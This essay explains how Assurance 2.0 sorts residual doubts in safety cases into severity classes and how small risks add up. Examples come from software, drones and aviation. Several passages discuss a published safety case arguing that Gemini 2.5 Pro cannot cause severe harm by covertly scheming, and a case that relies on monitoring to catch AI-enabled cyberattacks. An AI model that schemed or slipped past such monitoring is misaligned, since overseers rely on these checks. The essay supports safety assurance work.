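# Severity classes for residual risks in safety cases, and how small risks add up

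## Safety cases, doubts and residual risks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, aircraft and other systems whose failure could kill people, and some AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Safety cases are one kind of assurance case, a term that also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. Some doubts always remain when the argument is complete, and someone has to decide whether the system may go into use despite them. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International address these doubts in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they sort the risks that such doubts pose into four severity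 classes (significant, minor, manageable and negligible), because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

A reviewer has to approve the control software of a dangerous machine. A static analyser, a program that searches code for faults without running it, has produced a hundred warnings that it could not settle. Engineers have read the code behind every warning and judged each one a false alarm. They are probably right, but people make mistakes in this kind of reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each warning leaves a 5 in a million chance per year of a serious accident, and that the threshold for concern, the level of risk above which a doubt or a set of doubts may not be left as it is, is 1 in 10,000 per year. Each warning then carries a twentieth of the risk that the threshold allows. A reviewer who considers the warnings one by one will accept all hundred,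 although their total risk could be 5 in 10,000 per year, five times the threshold.

### What a safety case contains and who judges it

The structured safety case dates from the 1970s. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the new requirement was an argument explaining how a system's design and the checks and tests made during its development combined to make it safe. In the 1990s practitioners gave the argument itself a structure. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings, and the top claim is the conclusion that the whole case has to establish. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. Each argument step gives reasons why one claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it, so a diagram of the case looks like a tree with the top claim at its root.

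Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a safety case to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are. For example, one step in a case about software testing concludes that the testing as a whole is sound from three subclaims: the means of telling a correct test result from a wrong one is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will go into use. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests, so the step needs a further claim to that effect, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. When the claims merely suggest the conclusion, something is missing, and the step can leave a doubt unstated.

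The developers of a system usually write its safety case, and assessors judge it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) expect assessors to understand the argument without rebuilding it, investigate the parts that worry them, and finish with a written judgement, called a "sentencing statement", that sets out what they understood, which doubts they pursued and what they decided. The separation matters because developers want a favourable answer and tend to read their own evidence as supporting one.

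Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined it with Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. In support of its case, DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems although nobody had hidden anything. Because the outage was an accident, it does not prove that the model is dangerous, but it does remove one reason for thinking the model safe. The reviewers also had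 to supply their own definition of severe harm because the published case had none, and without a definition nobody can say how large the risk behind any of the case's doubts is.

### From a vague doubt to a defeater

The CrowdStrike objection is a defeater, which is a recorded, specific reason why some part of a safety case may be wrong. Most defeaters start as vaguer doubts. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes an approach in which a reviewer can attach a note to any part of the argument, even if the note is only "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody must later either dismiss the note or turn it into an objection specific enough to investigate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specific defeater from a safety case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone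 can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that unexpected wind shear or turbulence may occur higher up.

In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. An open doubt, even one as vague as the note, immediately makes the claim it points to unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the tree. A single open doubt anywhere in the tree therefore keeps the case from being complete. If investigation shows that the defeater is right, the claim normally stays unsupported and does not become false, because a good objection to an argument seldom proves the opposite of its conclusion. For example, the drone may well cope with turbulence even though the case has not shown that it does.

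Bloomfield and Rushby's favourite example is a system designed to survive two faults. One step in its safety case goes through the faults the system may meet and argues that it survives them. A reviewer doubts that the step covers everything and, after some thought, turns this doubt into a defeater, which is that a third fault may occur. How the developers respond depends on what they find.

The developers may be able to refute the defeater, for instance by showing that only two parts of the system can fail in the relevant way. The claims above it then regain their support, and the defeater can stay in the file as a comment so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer. The investigation may instead confirm the defeater, for instance by finding that three faults are quite possible on a long mission. The developers must then change the argument and probably the system as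 well, perhaps by adding another backup or a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the system runs.

In the remaining outcome, the defeater is correct but the developers accept it. Experience indicates that protection against two faults is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is still possible. Removing the defeater completely would mean designing for three faults, and someone could then ask about a fourth. The developers instead estimate how likely a third fault is and how bad the result would be. If the risk is small enough, they record the defeater as a residual doubt, meaning one that people have examined and knowingly left in place. The residual risk is the likelihood that the doubt will matter multiplied by the severity of the result.

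Bloomfield and Rushby also consider recording this as an assumption that no more than two faults will occur, with a probability attached. They prefer the defeater because it makes the concern more explicit. This seems right, because a later reader can easily mistake an assumption for a settled fact. A defeater keeps the doubt visible, which is necessary if it is to be counted when residual risks are added up.

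Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and with little common structure. The card they propose has fields for why someone raised or dismissed a defeater, its severity and likelihood, and the risks that remain after a repair. A repair that mostly works reduces a sustained defeater to a smaller residual doubt, and every later count will omit that doubt if nobody writes it down.

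### Why an accepted doubt does not spoil the case

Bloomfield and Rushby want the justification for a safety case's top claim to be indefeasible, a term they take from epistemology. A justification is indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard allows residual doubts that would not change the decision, such as the doubt about the third fault. The developers know that this fault could happen, have weighed it, and have decided to go ahead, so raising it again would not change their decision. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or when people know of a doubt but have made no conscious decision about it.

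The standard also gives developers and assessors a point at which they may stop, which is useful because anyone can go on inventing objections to an argument. But no one can know that every credible doubt has come to light, and Bloomfield and Rushby grant that the standard is very demanding in an uncertain world. They ask for confidence after a thorough search, so indefeasibility is partly a judgement about how well people have looked.

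Suppose the reviewer has considered each of the hundred warnings and consciously accepted it. Each acceptance is reasonable on its own, but if the reviewer then added the risks together and found a total five times the threshold, the decision to approve the system would change. The safety case was therefore not indefeasible, even though every doubt had been considered.

### The debt that accepted doubts create

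In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that a finished case may contain no unrefuted defeaters "except those identified as residual risks". This exception is convenient, but it has a drawback when assessors evaluate the argument.

Assurance 2.0 has two positive assessments, and both normally leave out residual doubts. The logical assessment checks whether the steps fit together and whether people have good reason to believe each of them. The optional probabilistic assessment starts from people's confidence in the evidence and carries it up the tree to the top claim. In the logical assessment, the scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues describe gives a residual doubt the value "false", the same value that a refuted defeater gets, even though nobody has refuted the doubt. For the two-fault system, this treats a third fault as impossible, although the developers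 have just agreed that it could happen.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd to gain confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring doubts that might expose those faults. They argue that the ignored risks are insignificant, and in the 2024 paper they accept that this means they "incur an obligation to justify this assumption". For each residual doubt, someone must show that the likelihood that ignoring it was a mistake, combined with the worst possible consequence, is below the threshold for concern.

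A safety case can therefore pass the logical assessment whether it has one residual doubt or a hundred. The confidence figure for the top claim can also be the same for both, unless the developers choose to put numbers on the doubts. The separate assessment of residual risks therefore has to account for how many doubts people have set aside. Someone must justify ignoring the doubts together, because each of the reviewer's hundred warnings would meet an obligation that applied only to individual doubts.

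### Where residual doubts come from

Bloomfield and Rushby look for the doubts that need this justification by asking how a claim could be false despite the argument for it. They identify three sources and add the doubt from each to get an upper limit on the total doubt in the claim.

One source of doubt is a step in the argument that does not quite entail its conclusion. For example, a step that covers every case up to two faults leaves the conclusion open if a third occurs. Any step that goes through a list of hazards may have the same gap, because engineers can search diligently and still not know that they have found them all.

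Evidence is another source of residual doubts. Assessors weigh each piece of evidence before they accept it, but small weaknesses that recur can still leave a doubt, as the hundred warnings do. If engineers have to dismiss an analyser's false alarms by hand, the chance of a slip lowers confidence in each result only a little, and the reduction is easily overlooked among the details of each step. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see merit in recording such a weakness as a separate residual doubt, so that its cumulative effect is recognised.

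The remaining source is reasoning that may not fit its context. The 2020 paper gives the example of statistical testing of nuclear systems. A long run of random tests without a failure can support a claim about how rarely a system will fail, provided that the tests resemble the demands the system will meet in service. Even sound theory may not apply to a system whose real use differs from the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that it may sometimes be acceptable to leave a doubt in place when a step is probably right but its written justification is weak. But if people suspect that the step is wrong, the consequences could be serious, and they must investigate the doubt and remove it.

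Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a fourth source, contextual doubt, which is uncertainty about conditions in the outside world that the developer cannot control but that affect whether the system is safe. They describe their analysis as preliminary, and the new source may not be separate from the others. A third fault may also come from the surroundings, and Bloomfield and Rushby classify it under steps that do not entail their conclusions. Another of their examples, an advance elsewhere that makes a cryptographic key too short, also concerns the outside world. An assessor who entered such a doubt under two headings would count it twice. The fourth source is probably more useful as a prompt when looking for doubts than as an extra term when adding them up.

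Barrett and colleagues show how hard it can be to assess doubts about the outside world. They take a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which the developer commits to detecting any new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. That commitment depends on a claim that monitoring will detect every such attack within one day. Attackers try to stay hidden and sometimes succeed for a long time, so Barrett and colleagues suppose that a residual doubt remains about whether detection will be fast enough. To accept that doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely late detection is and how much harm the attack could do in the meantime. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody could foresee these attacks, and it is hard to give a convincing estimate of the harm from an unforeseen attack.

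*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case about AI agents working inside a company. One is the possibility that continued use of the agents will change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, which challenges the claim that all residual risks have been identified. The paper rates this defeater "High" and adds that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, a defeater counts as a residual doubt only if someone shows that its risk is small, so being unresolvable is not enough. If nobody can show this, the developers have to change the system or restrict its use.

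## The four severity classes and how to sort a doubt into them

To show that a residual risk is small enough, someone has to compare it with the threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby do this for single doubts and groups of similar doubts, and in the 2024 paper they define four possible results.

A risk is significant when "an individual residual doubt poses a risk that is above the threshold for concern". Developers have to treat such a doubt like any other defeater and either eliminate it or reduce its risk. A third fault on a long mission could be an example.

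A risk is minor when the doubt behind it is below the threshold on its own, but "many such might cumulatively exceed the threshold". The example is unresolved warnings from a static analyser. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to manage these risks explicitly, because "10 might be OK, but not 100".

A set of minor risks is manageable when its "number and cumulative severity are below the threshold of concern". This definition has no example, but ten of those warnings would presumably qualify.

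Doubts are negligible when many of the same sort "collectively pose a risk that is below the threshold for concern". This can happen when a source of doubt turns up many times but people judge it trivial. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a static analyser's "style" warnings, which concern code layout and seldom affect what the code does. They add that this depends on local policy, so one organisation may dismiss warnings that another takes seriously.

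The 2022 technical report from which the paper derives has a slightly different scheme. In its May 2024 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby list "three levels (plus 1, see below)": significant, minor and negligible. They introduce manageable later, in a passage on what to do about minor risks. A category of minor risks is manageable if developers can keep the number and cumulative severity of those risks below the threshold. In the paper, which appeared in September 2024, manageable is one of four listed levels. Bloomfield and Rushby revised the paper in August 2025, but only to correct typos and add a note on recent work.

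The older arrangement is easier to understand than a list of four levels. Significant and minor describe single doubts, while manageable and negligible describe groups of doubts, so a doubt can be minor while its group is manageable. A list of four levels looks like a single scale with manageable just above negligible, and a reader may wonder whether a particular doubt is minor or manageable.

Clarissa, the software that supports Assurance 2.0, uses the three-level scale. Developers can label each active defeater with its estimated severity, and the software reports the total in each category. But a developer who labels one style warning negligible is also making a claim about all the others, because the definition of negligible covers every doubt of that kind.

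### The definitions in symbols

Let *r* be the risk that one doubt poses, *T* the threshold, *n* the number of doubts in a group and *R* the group's total risk. If every doubt has the same risk and the risks add, *R* = *n* × *r*.

| Class | What it describes | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | one doubt | *r* > *T* | developers must eliminate the doubt or reduce its risk |
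| Minor | one doubt | *r* < *T*, but *n* × *r* could exceed *T* | developers must count it with others like it |
| Manageable | a group of minor risks | *R* < *T* while someone limits *n* | the group may stay within that limit |
| Negligible | all doubts of one kind | *R* < *T* at any plausible *n* | the doubts may stay |

It is more natural to read the definition of manageable as a limit on the number of doubts, because the literal wording compares that number with a level of risk, which makes no sense. A group of *n* doubts, each carrying risk *r*, stays below the threshold *T* only while *n* is less than *T* divided by *r*, so the developers have to know that limit and stay under it. Each of the analyser's warnings carries a twentieth of the threshold, so there must be fewer than 20 of them.

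The classes also have no name for a group in which every doubt is minor but the total is above the threshold. Such a group is neither manageable nor negligible, yet no doubt in it is significant. The hundred warnings form such a group. The developers cannot leave the group as it is, even though no single warning is responsible for the excess.

The definitions of manageable and negligible overlap. Ten similar warnings whose total risk is half the threshold, for example, fit both. Bloomfield and Rushby do not explain what separates the two classes, but the conditions in the table rest on a reading that fits their wording. A manageable group, on this reading, is below the threshold because somebody limits the number of doubts, while a negligible group would be below it at any plausible number. If *N* is the largest plausible number, doubts of one kind are negligible when *N* × *r* is below *T*,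 and manageable when *n* × *r* is below *T* but *N* × *r* is not.

The technical report supports this reading. If a category of minor risks is manageable because developers can keep it below the threshold, it could presumably rise above the threshold without their effort. But the report also gives some support to a different reading, since Bloomfield and Rushby connect negligible doubts with "trivial consequences" there. In the paper, they left out consequences and described the source of doubt simply as trivial. The paper's broader wording seems better. A doubt may be trivial because little harm would follow or because it will almost never matter, and the definition is about risk, which combines the two.

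Bloomfield and Rushby's remark about self-driving cars illustrates the difference. A car's vision system may misread scenes for many reasons, each very rare. If the misreadings tend to persist, these reasons can together make the system fail quite often, so developers have to control how many there are. But a misreading is harmless if it affects only an isolated frame and the system reads the frames before and after it correctly. Developers could call such misreadings negligible if they had shown that the bad frames are isolated.

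### Questions for sorting a doubt

An assessor can turn the definitions into a short procedure and take each doubt through it in order:

1. Does anyone suspect that a step in the argument is wrong? If so, the doubt cannot be residual, and the developers have to investigate it and remove it.
2. Is there a defensible estimate of the doubt's risk, based on the worst result it could have? If not, the doubt has no class yet and stays open.
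3. Is the risk above the threshold, or too close to it for the estimate to settle the matter? If so, it is significant. The developers eliminate or reduce it, and anything that remains goes through the questions again. If not, the assessor puts the doubt together with others of the same kind and continues with the group.
4. Would the group's total stay below the threshold at the largest number of such doubts that could plausibly occur? If so, the doubts are negligible.
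5. Is the total below the threshold now, and will someone keep it there? If so, the doubts are minor and the group is manageable. If not, the doubts are still minor, but the group may not stay as it is.

An assessor needs the question about single doubts to know whether the developers should repair one doubt or reduce the number of them. The question isn't needed to find out whether the threshold is exceeded, because any group that contains a significant doubt will exceed it.

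Everything after the first question depends on an estimate, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to provide a method for making one. Developers may also leave the estimate out. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, DeepMind describes the defeaters it found itself as important but maintains that the case will hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* interprets this as DeepMind accepting the risks, but finds no figures and no explanation of why the risks were acceptable. Without figures or an explanation, nobody can tell whether these doubts are significant or minor. The paper suggests that outsiders estimate the residual risk themselves before looking at the developer's estimate, which should make them less likely to be influenced by a reassuring label.

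The developers also need a record of which doubts belong together. The card that Gohar and colleagues propose covers only one defeater, but it has a field for a tag, such as "data bias" or "invalid assumption", that developers could use to group defeaters.

A completed card does not settle the class, however. In one example, a drone combines several sensors to detect and avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone may waver between "avoid" and "ignore". Gohar and colleagues rate this defeater's severity "Moderate-to-High" and report that the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. They propose a repair that keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it is not available on every airframe, and some risk of missing an aircraft remains. To classify that risk, the developers would still have to estimate how often the drone will miss an aircraft after the repair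 and how often a miss would lead to a collision.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a single doubt carries a risk of 9 in 100,000 per year, nine-tenths of a threshold of 1 in 10,000. By the definitions its risk is minor, and if no other doubt resembles it, it forms a manageable group of one. It should not count as negligible, even if a second doubt of its kind could never arise, because that class is meant for trivial doubts that occur many times. But the risk would exceed the threshold if it were only 12% higher than estimated, and few estimates of rare events are that accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby say exact figures may be unnecessary as long as the risks are "well below some acceptable threshold", and this one is not. The cautious course is to treat the risk as significant until better evidence lowers the estimate.

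If a trivial warning occurs ten thousand times, each occurrence must carry a risk of less than 1 in 100 million per year for the total to stay below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year. A warning about spacing should easily meet this standard in a language where spacing has no effect on the program. A warning about confusing variable names may not, because a programmer who misreads a name could introduce a fault later. Ten thousand warnings with a risk of 1 in a billion each add up to a tenth of the threshold, but at 5 in 100 million each they add up to five times the threshold, even though every warning still looks harmless on its own.

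A risk of catastrophe can still be minor if the catastrophe is unlikely enough. Suppose that a doubt has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of leading to a catastrophe that the assessors count as a thousand times as bad as the serious accident for which they set the threshold. Multiplying that chance by a thousand gives the equivalent of a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of the serious accident. This is a tenth of the threshold, so the risk is minor.

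But Bloomfield and Rushby ask for the likelihood that people were wrong to accept the doubt, so the assessors have to allow for mistakes in their own analysis. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening per year. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, ten times the original figure. After the same weighting, the risk is slightly above the threshold and therefore significant. The class of such a doubt can depend more on how much people trust the analysis than on the number it produces.

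A suspicion that a step in the argument is wrong does not belong in any class, however low someone estimates the risk. Developers who accept the possibility of a third fault can estimate how often it will happen because they know what their argument leaves out. If they suspect that a step is wrong, they do not know what they are missing, and their estimate may well depend on the same faulty reasoning.

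DeepMind's inference that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm is a good example. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, the reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software release in August 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. That loss is below the $1 billion the reviewers chose as one mark of severe harm, so the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, is the stronger counterexample. DeepMind would have to explain why it does not apply or find another argument, and could not answer it by assigning the doubt a small risk.

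### Scales that use the same words for harm

Engineers also use "minor" and "negligible" to describe how severe a harm is, regardless of how likely it is. DSI's *MIL-STD-882D Design Template*, a help page for engineering software, lists the four categories in the US military's system safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. MIL-STD-1629A, a military standard for analysing how equipment fails, has the same categories except that the lowest is "minor". The later safety standard MIL-STD-882E keeps "negligible". In aircraft certification, a minor failure condition reduces safety only slightly, for instance by giving the crew a little more work.

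On the military scales, "minor" and "negligible" name the same category. In Assurance 2.0 they have different meanings, because developers have to keep count of minor risks but may stop counting negligible ones. A doubt about a catastrophic failure can also pose a minor risk if the failure is unlikely enough. An engineer who copies "minor" from a hazard analysis into a list of residual risks has therefore classified the harm and left out the likelihood. A manager who sees a minor residual risk in a safety case and concludes that nobody could be badly hurt may be making a worse mistake.

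Gohar and colleagues use "minor" in yet another sense. Their card rates severity by how much a defeater challenges the reasoning, from a minor gap to a critical failure, and treats likelihood separately. A small gap in the reasoning can hide a large risk. For example, the two-fault argument omits only one possibility, a third fault, but that fault could destroy the system. Recording the estimated likelihood and the worst result beside each class would prevent most of these misunderstandings.

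### Assurance deficits

Researchers at the University of York had proposed grades for a similar purpose before Assurance 2.0 existed. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes guidance from 2009 for software that must comply with a British defence safety standard. They use "assurance deficit" to mean an uncertainty or lack of information that affects how much confidence in a claim is justified. To judge a deficit's impact, developers first ask how important the claim is to the overall safety argument, then how much the missing information could add to confidence in it. Claims about a voter, which compares the outputs of redundant parts, need more confidence than claims about components that do less to reduce risk.

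A deficit receives one of three grades, depending on its impact. An intolerable deficit has an impact too high to justify under any circumstances. A broadly acceptable deficit has a negligible impact, and developers need not address it further. A potentially tolerable deficit falls between these two, and it may stay only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to its impact. Menon and colleagues stress that the grade depends on the system, so an assumption that is broadly acceptable in one safety argument may be intolerable in another. The same must be true of the four classes, so developers who reuse part of an old safety case have to sort its doubts again.

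"Intolerable" corresponds roughly to "significant", but the other grades have no exact equivalents in Assurance 2.0. Menon and colleagues judge deficits one at a time and give no rule for adding them up, so a reviewer who used their grades could accept all hundred warnings. The main advantage of Bloomfield and Rushby's classes is that they make the reviewer consider the warnings as a group.

The York grades have the advantage of taking cost into account. The definitions of the four classes give developers no reason to shrink a manageable group, even if a cheap tool could settle half the warnings. Under the cost test, they would have to buy the tool. But developers can also use that test to justify leaving a deficit with a fairly high impact because it would be expensive to address, whereas a significant risk stays significant whatever the repair costs. Developers could combine the two approaches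 by applying the cost test only to groups already below the threshold.

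## Setting the threshold and estimating each doubt

All four classes depend on the threshold for concern. But a figure such as 1 in 10,000 means little until the people who set it specify the harm, who would suffer it, and over what exposure.

### What a threshold has to specify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) specifies all of this for large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Its most serious category of harm is the catastrophic failure condition, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The people at risk are mainly those on board, but manufacturers should also consider ground crew where relevant. The exposure is an average flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that this average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the operating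 life of all aeroplanes of one type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly.

The unit of exposure affects how large a risk looks. Engineers normally calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the chance of the condition on a typical flight by the flight's length. A danger that arises only at landing therefore looks one-fifth as large on ten-hour flights as on two-hour flights, although passengers face it once per flight either way.

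The reviewer's threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year needs the same detail. Suppose it means the chance that one machine, in one year of normal use, has an accident that kills or permanently disables anyone, whether an operator or a visitor. A company with a hundred machines, each at the threshold, should expect one of these accidents about every hundred years. If the threshold applied to the whole company, each machine would have to be a hundred times safer.

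Barrett and colleagues pointed out in early 2025 that makers of cars and aircraft have standards for how much assurance a given level of risk requires, while developers of the most advanced AI had to decide for themselves. They suggest that a developer could claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated financial loss or number of deaths is below a stated percentage. This claim doesn't specify a period, so the percentage could apply to a month or to the whole time the model is in use.

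A stricter threshold is not always safer. In *Equipment, Systems, and Installations in Part 23 Airplanes* (1999), guidance it has since revised, the FAA argued that standards developed for airliners had required unrealistically low failure probabilities in small aeroplanes. Pilot error caused most accidents in these aeroplanes, and terrain warnings and better weather displays might have prevented some of them. But such devices were too expensive for many owners, and certification added to the cost. The FAA concluded that different failure probabilities were justified for small aeroplanes.

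### Fixing the total first

Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a value for the threshold. They recommend that experts set it as well as they can and document their reasons, and they hope that historical experience and cautious statistical models will eventually help.

They also use one threshold for both single doubts and totals, so minor doubts can together exceed it. Suppose two doubts each carry a risk of 9 in 100,000 per year, nine-tenths of the threshold. Each is minor by the definitions, but together they reach 18 in 100,000, almost twice the threshold. The test for groups will catch this if the doubts are of the same kind, but if one concerns a sensor and the other the software, an assessor may put them in separate groups and pass both.

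The remedy is to set the total first and then divide it. If the developers expect 20 doubts and the total may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per year, an equal share is 5 in a million per year, which is the risk of each of the analyser's warnings. The developers could also divide the total unequally, giving half to the software and a quarter to the sensors, and keeping the rest for doubts found later.

A safety case can still pass when one doubt exceeds its share, because passing depends on the total and another doubt may need less than its own share. The shares help engineers see early that one doubt is taking up too much of the total, before they have estimated the others.

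### How aircraft regulators divided their target

Aircraft certification has used this method for decades. EASA explains that historical evidence indicated about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures in the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of them. It seemed reasonable to require that new designs do no worse, so the chance of a serious accident from all system failures together should be at most 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

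Nobody can tell whether an aeroplane meets that target until someone has analysed all its systems numerically and combined the results. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, that an aeroplane has about one hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The FAA traces the method to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulators found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard in order to check the total, so they assumed that there were no more than a hundred conditions. For each condition, manufacturers still add up the chances of all the combinations of failures that could cause it, and compare the sum with 1 in a billion. Because of the assumption, they don't have to add the sums for all the conditions together.

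If the real number of conditions is larger, an aeroplane can meet every individual limit and still miss the target. With 300 conditions at the limit, the total is 3 in 10 million per flight hour. With 1,000, it is 1 in a million, which was the historical rate for serious accidents from all the causes the regulators considered. The FAA can also count a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion, so even a hundred conditions could total 3 in 10 million. But many conditions may be far below their limits, which would lower the total.

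Besides the division, regulators require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA adds that a calculated figure of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. It does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate, and has kept them because aeroplanes designed under the whole system of rules have had an acceptable safety record. Developers who use the arithmetic in a safety case without the other rules cannot cite that record as support.

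A target for risk per hour also allows more catastrophic events in a larger fleet. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes a calculation from a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year at a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour, would have one catastrophic event in thirty-odd years. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never". Ladkin points out that fleets are now much larger, with 1,115 Boeing 787s in service when he wrote. With the same hours and risk, that fleet would have a catastrophic event about every three years.

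The reviewer of the machine has one advantage over the aircraft regulators, because anyone can count the warnings the analyser produces. If the developers planned for 20 warnings at 5 in a million per year each and the analyser produces a hundred, the combined risk at that rate would exceed the planned total. The developers must then either settle most of the warnings or reduce the risk of each to below 1 in a million per year.

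### From doubt to risk

Assessors have to turn a doubt into a risk before they can compare it with its share. Safety cases often conclude that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and assessors might be 90% confident in that conclusion. The remaining 10% doubt is not yet a risk of failure, because a system can contain a fault for years without failing.

Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two by considering both possibilities. If the system has no such fault, it cannot suffer a critical failure, because they define a fault as a defect that could lead to one. The whole chance of failure therefore comes from the possibility that the system is faulty:

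probability of failure = probability of failing if faulty × (1 − confidence that there is no fault)

A confidence of 0.9 that a system has no faults leaves a 1 in 10 chance that it has one. If a faulty system would fail on 1 in 100 demands (occasions when it has to act), the overall probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 per demand.

Bloomfield and Rushby use these figures to reinterpret early practice in nuclear power. Regulators seem to have presumed that a reactor's protection system was faulty, which amounts to a confidence of zero, and they required enough random testing to show that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted that modest assurance justified a confidence of 0.9, they could have reached the same result by testing to 1 in 100, which takes about a tenth as many tests.

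The result has to be in the same units as the threshold. If every failure of the protection system causes a serious accident, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand meets a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year only if demands come no more than once in ten years.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this version of the formula is simplified. A full treatment has to distinguish chance in the world from people's lack of knowledge, and has to justify estimating the two quantities separately. As an invented example, suppose that an assessor considers it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless. Careful developers would leave a fault with probability 0.02, and their faulty system would fail on 0.2% of demands. For careless developers, the figures are 0.18 and 1.8%. Multiplying the averages, 0.1 and 1%, gives 1 in 1,000 again. But working out the risk for each kind of developer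 and then averaging gives about 1.6 in 1,000, because the developers who are more likely to leave a fault also leave worse ones.

The formula also works for a single doubt. One of the analyser's warnings could carry its risk of 5 in a million per year because there is a 1 in 100 chance that the engineer misjudged it, and a 1 in 2,000 chance per year that the fault would then cause a serious accident. If a misjudged warning were instead certain to cause a serious accident within the year, the same 1 in 100 chance would put the risk at a hundred times the threshold.

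### Why confidence cannot reach 1 in a billion

The formula does not work for the aviation limit. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aircraft regulators seem to presume that a faulty system will fail, so the probability of failing if faulty is 1. Assessors would then need 0.999999999 confidence that the system has no fault, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". To justify that confidence, assessors would have to wrongly clear only one system in a billion.

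A less pessimistic assumption does not help enough. If confidence is 0.9, a faulty system must fail no more than once in 100 million hours to meet the target of 1 in a billion per hour. One aeroplane would have to fly continuously for more than 11,000 years to reach that many hours. If confidence is 0.999, the figure falls to a million hours, or 114 years of continuous flight. But Bloomfield and Rushby expect that general methods for calculating confidence may struggle to reach even 0.9. They conclude that no credible combination of confidence and failure rate meets the target, and instead explain aircraft safety with a model of survival over a long period of operation.

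The reviewer's threshold is much easier to meet. At a confidence of 0.9, a faulty machine would have to cause a serious accident less than once in 1,000 years of use. Engineers might be able to support this with tests and records from similar machines. Before choosing a far stricter threshold, a developer should check whether any evidence could show that the system meets it.

### Ways to estimate one doubt

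Ideally, Bloomfield and Rushby would have assessors trace each doubt through the faults it might lead to and the failures those might cause, assuming the worst case throughout. They consider this feasible for some doubts, such as how many sensors might fail. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But if ice blocks all three on 1 in 10,000 missions, the true chance is about 100,000 times higher. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to study whether failures they assumed to be independent really are.

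Worst-case reasoning is less useful for the analyser's warnings. Almost any fault in a dangerous machine could, at worst, cause a serious accident, so almost every warning gets the same answer. Bloomfield and Rushby think the best option here may be to collect statistics on how reliably people review such warnings, since the consequences of a missed fault seem very hard to determine.

They supply no error rates, so developers would have to collect their own. Developers could count how often the engineers had been wrong about old warnings that a better tool has since settled. If the engineers had made no mistakes in 300 warnings, the developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. This bound may be too optimistic, because warnings that a tool can settle are probably easier for people as well.

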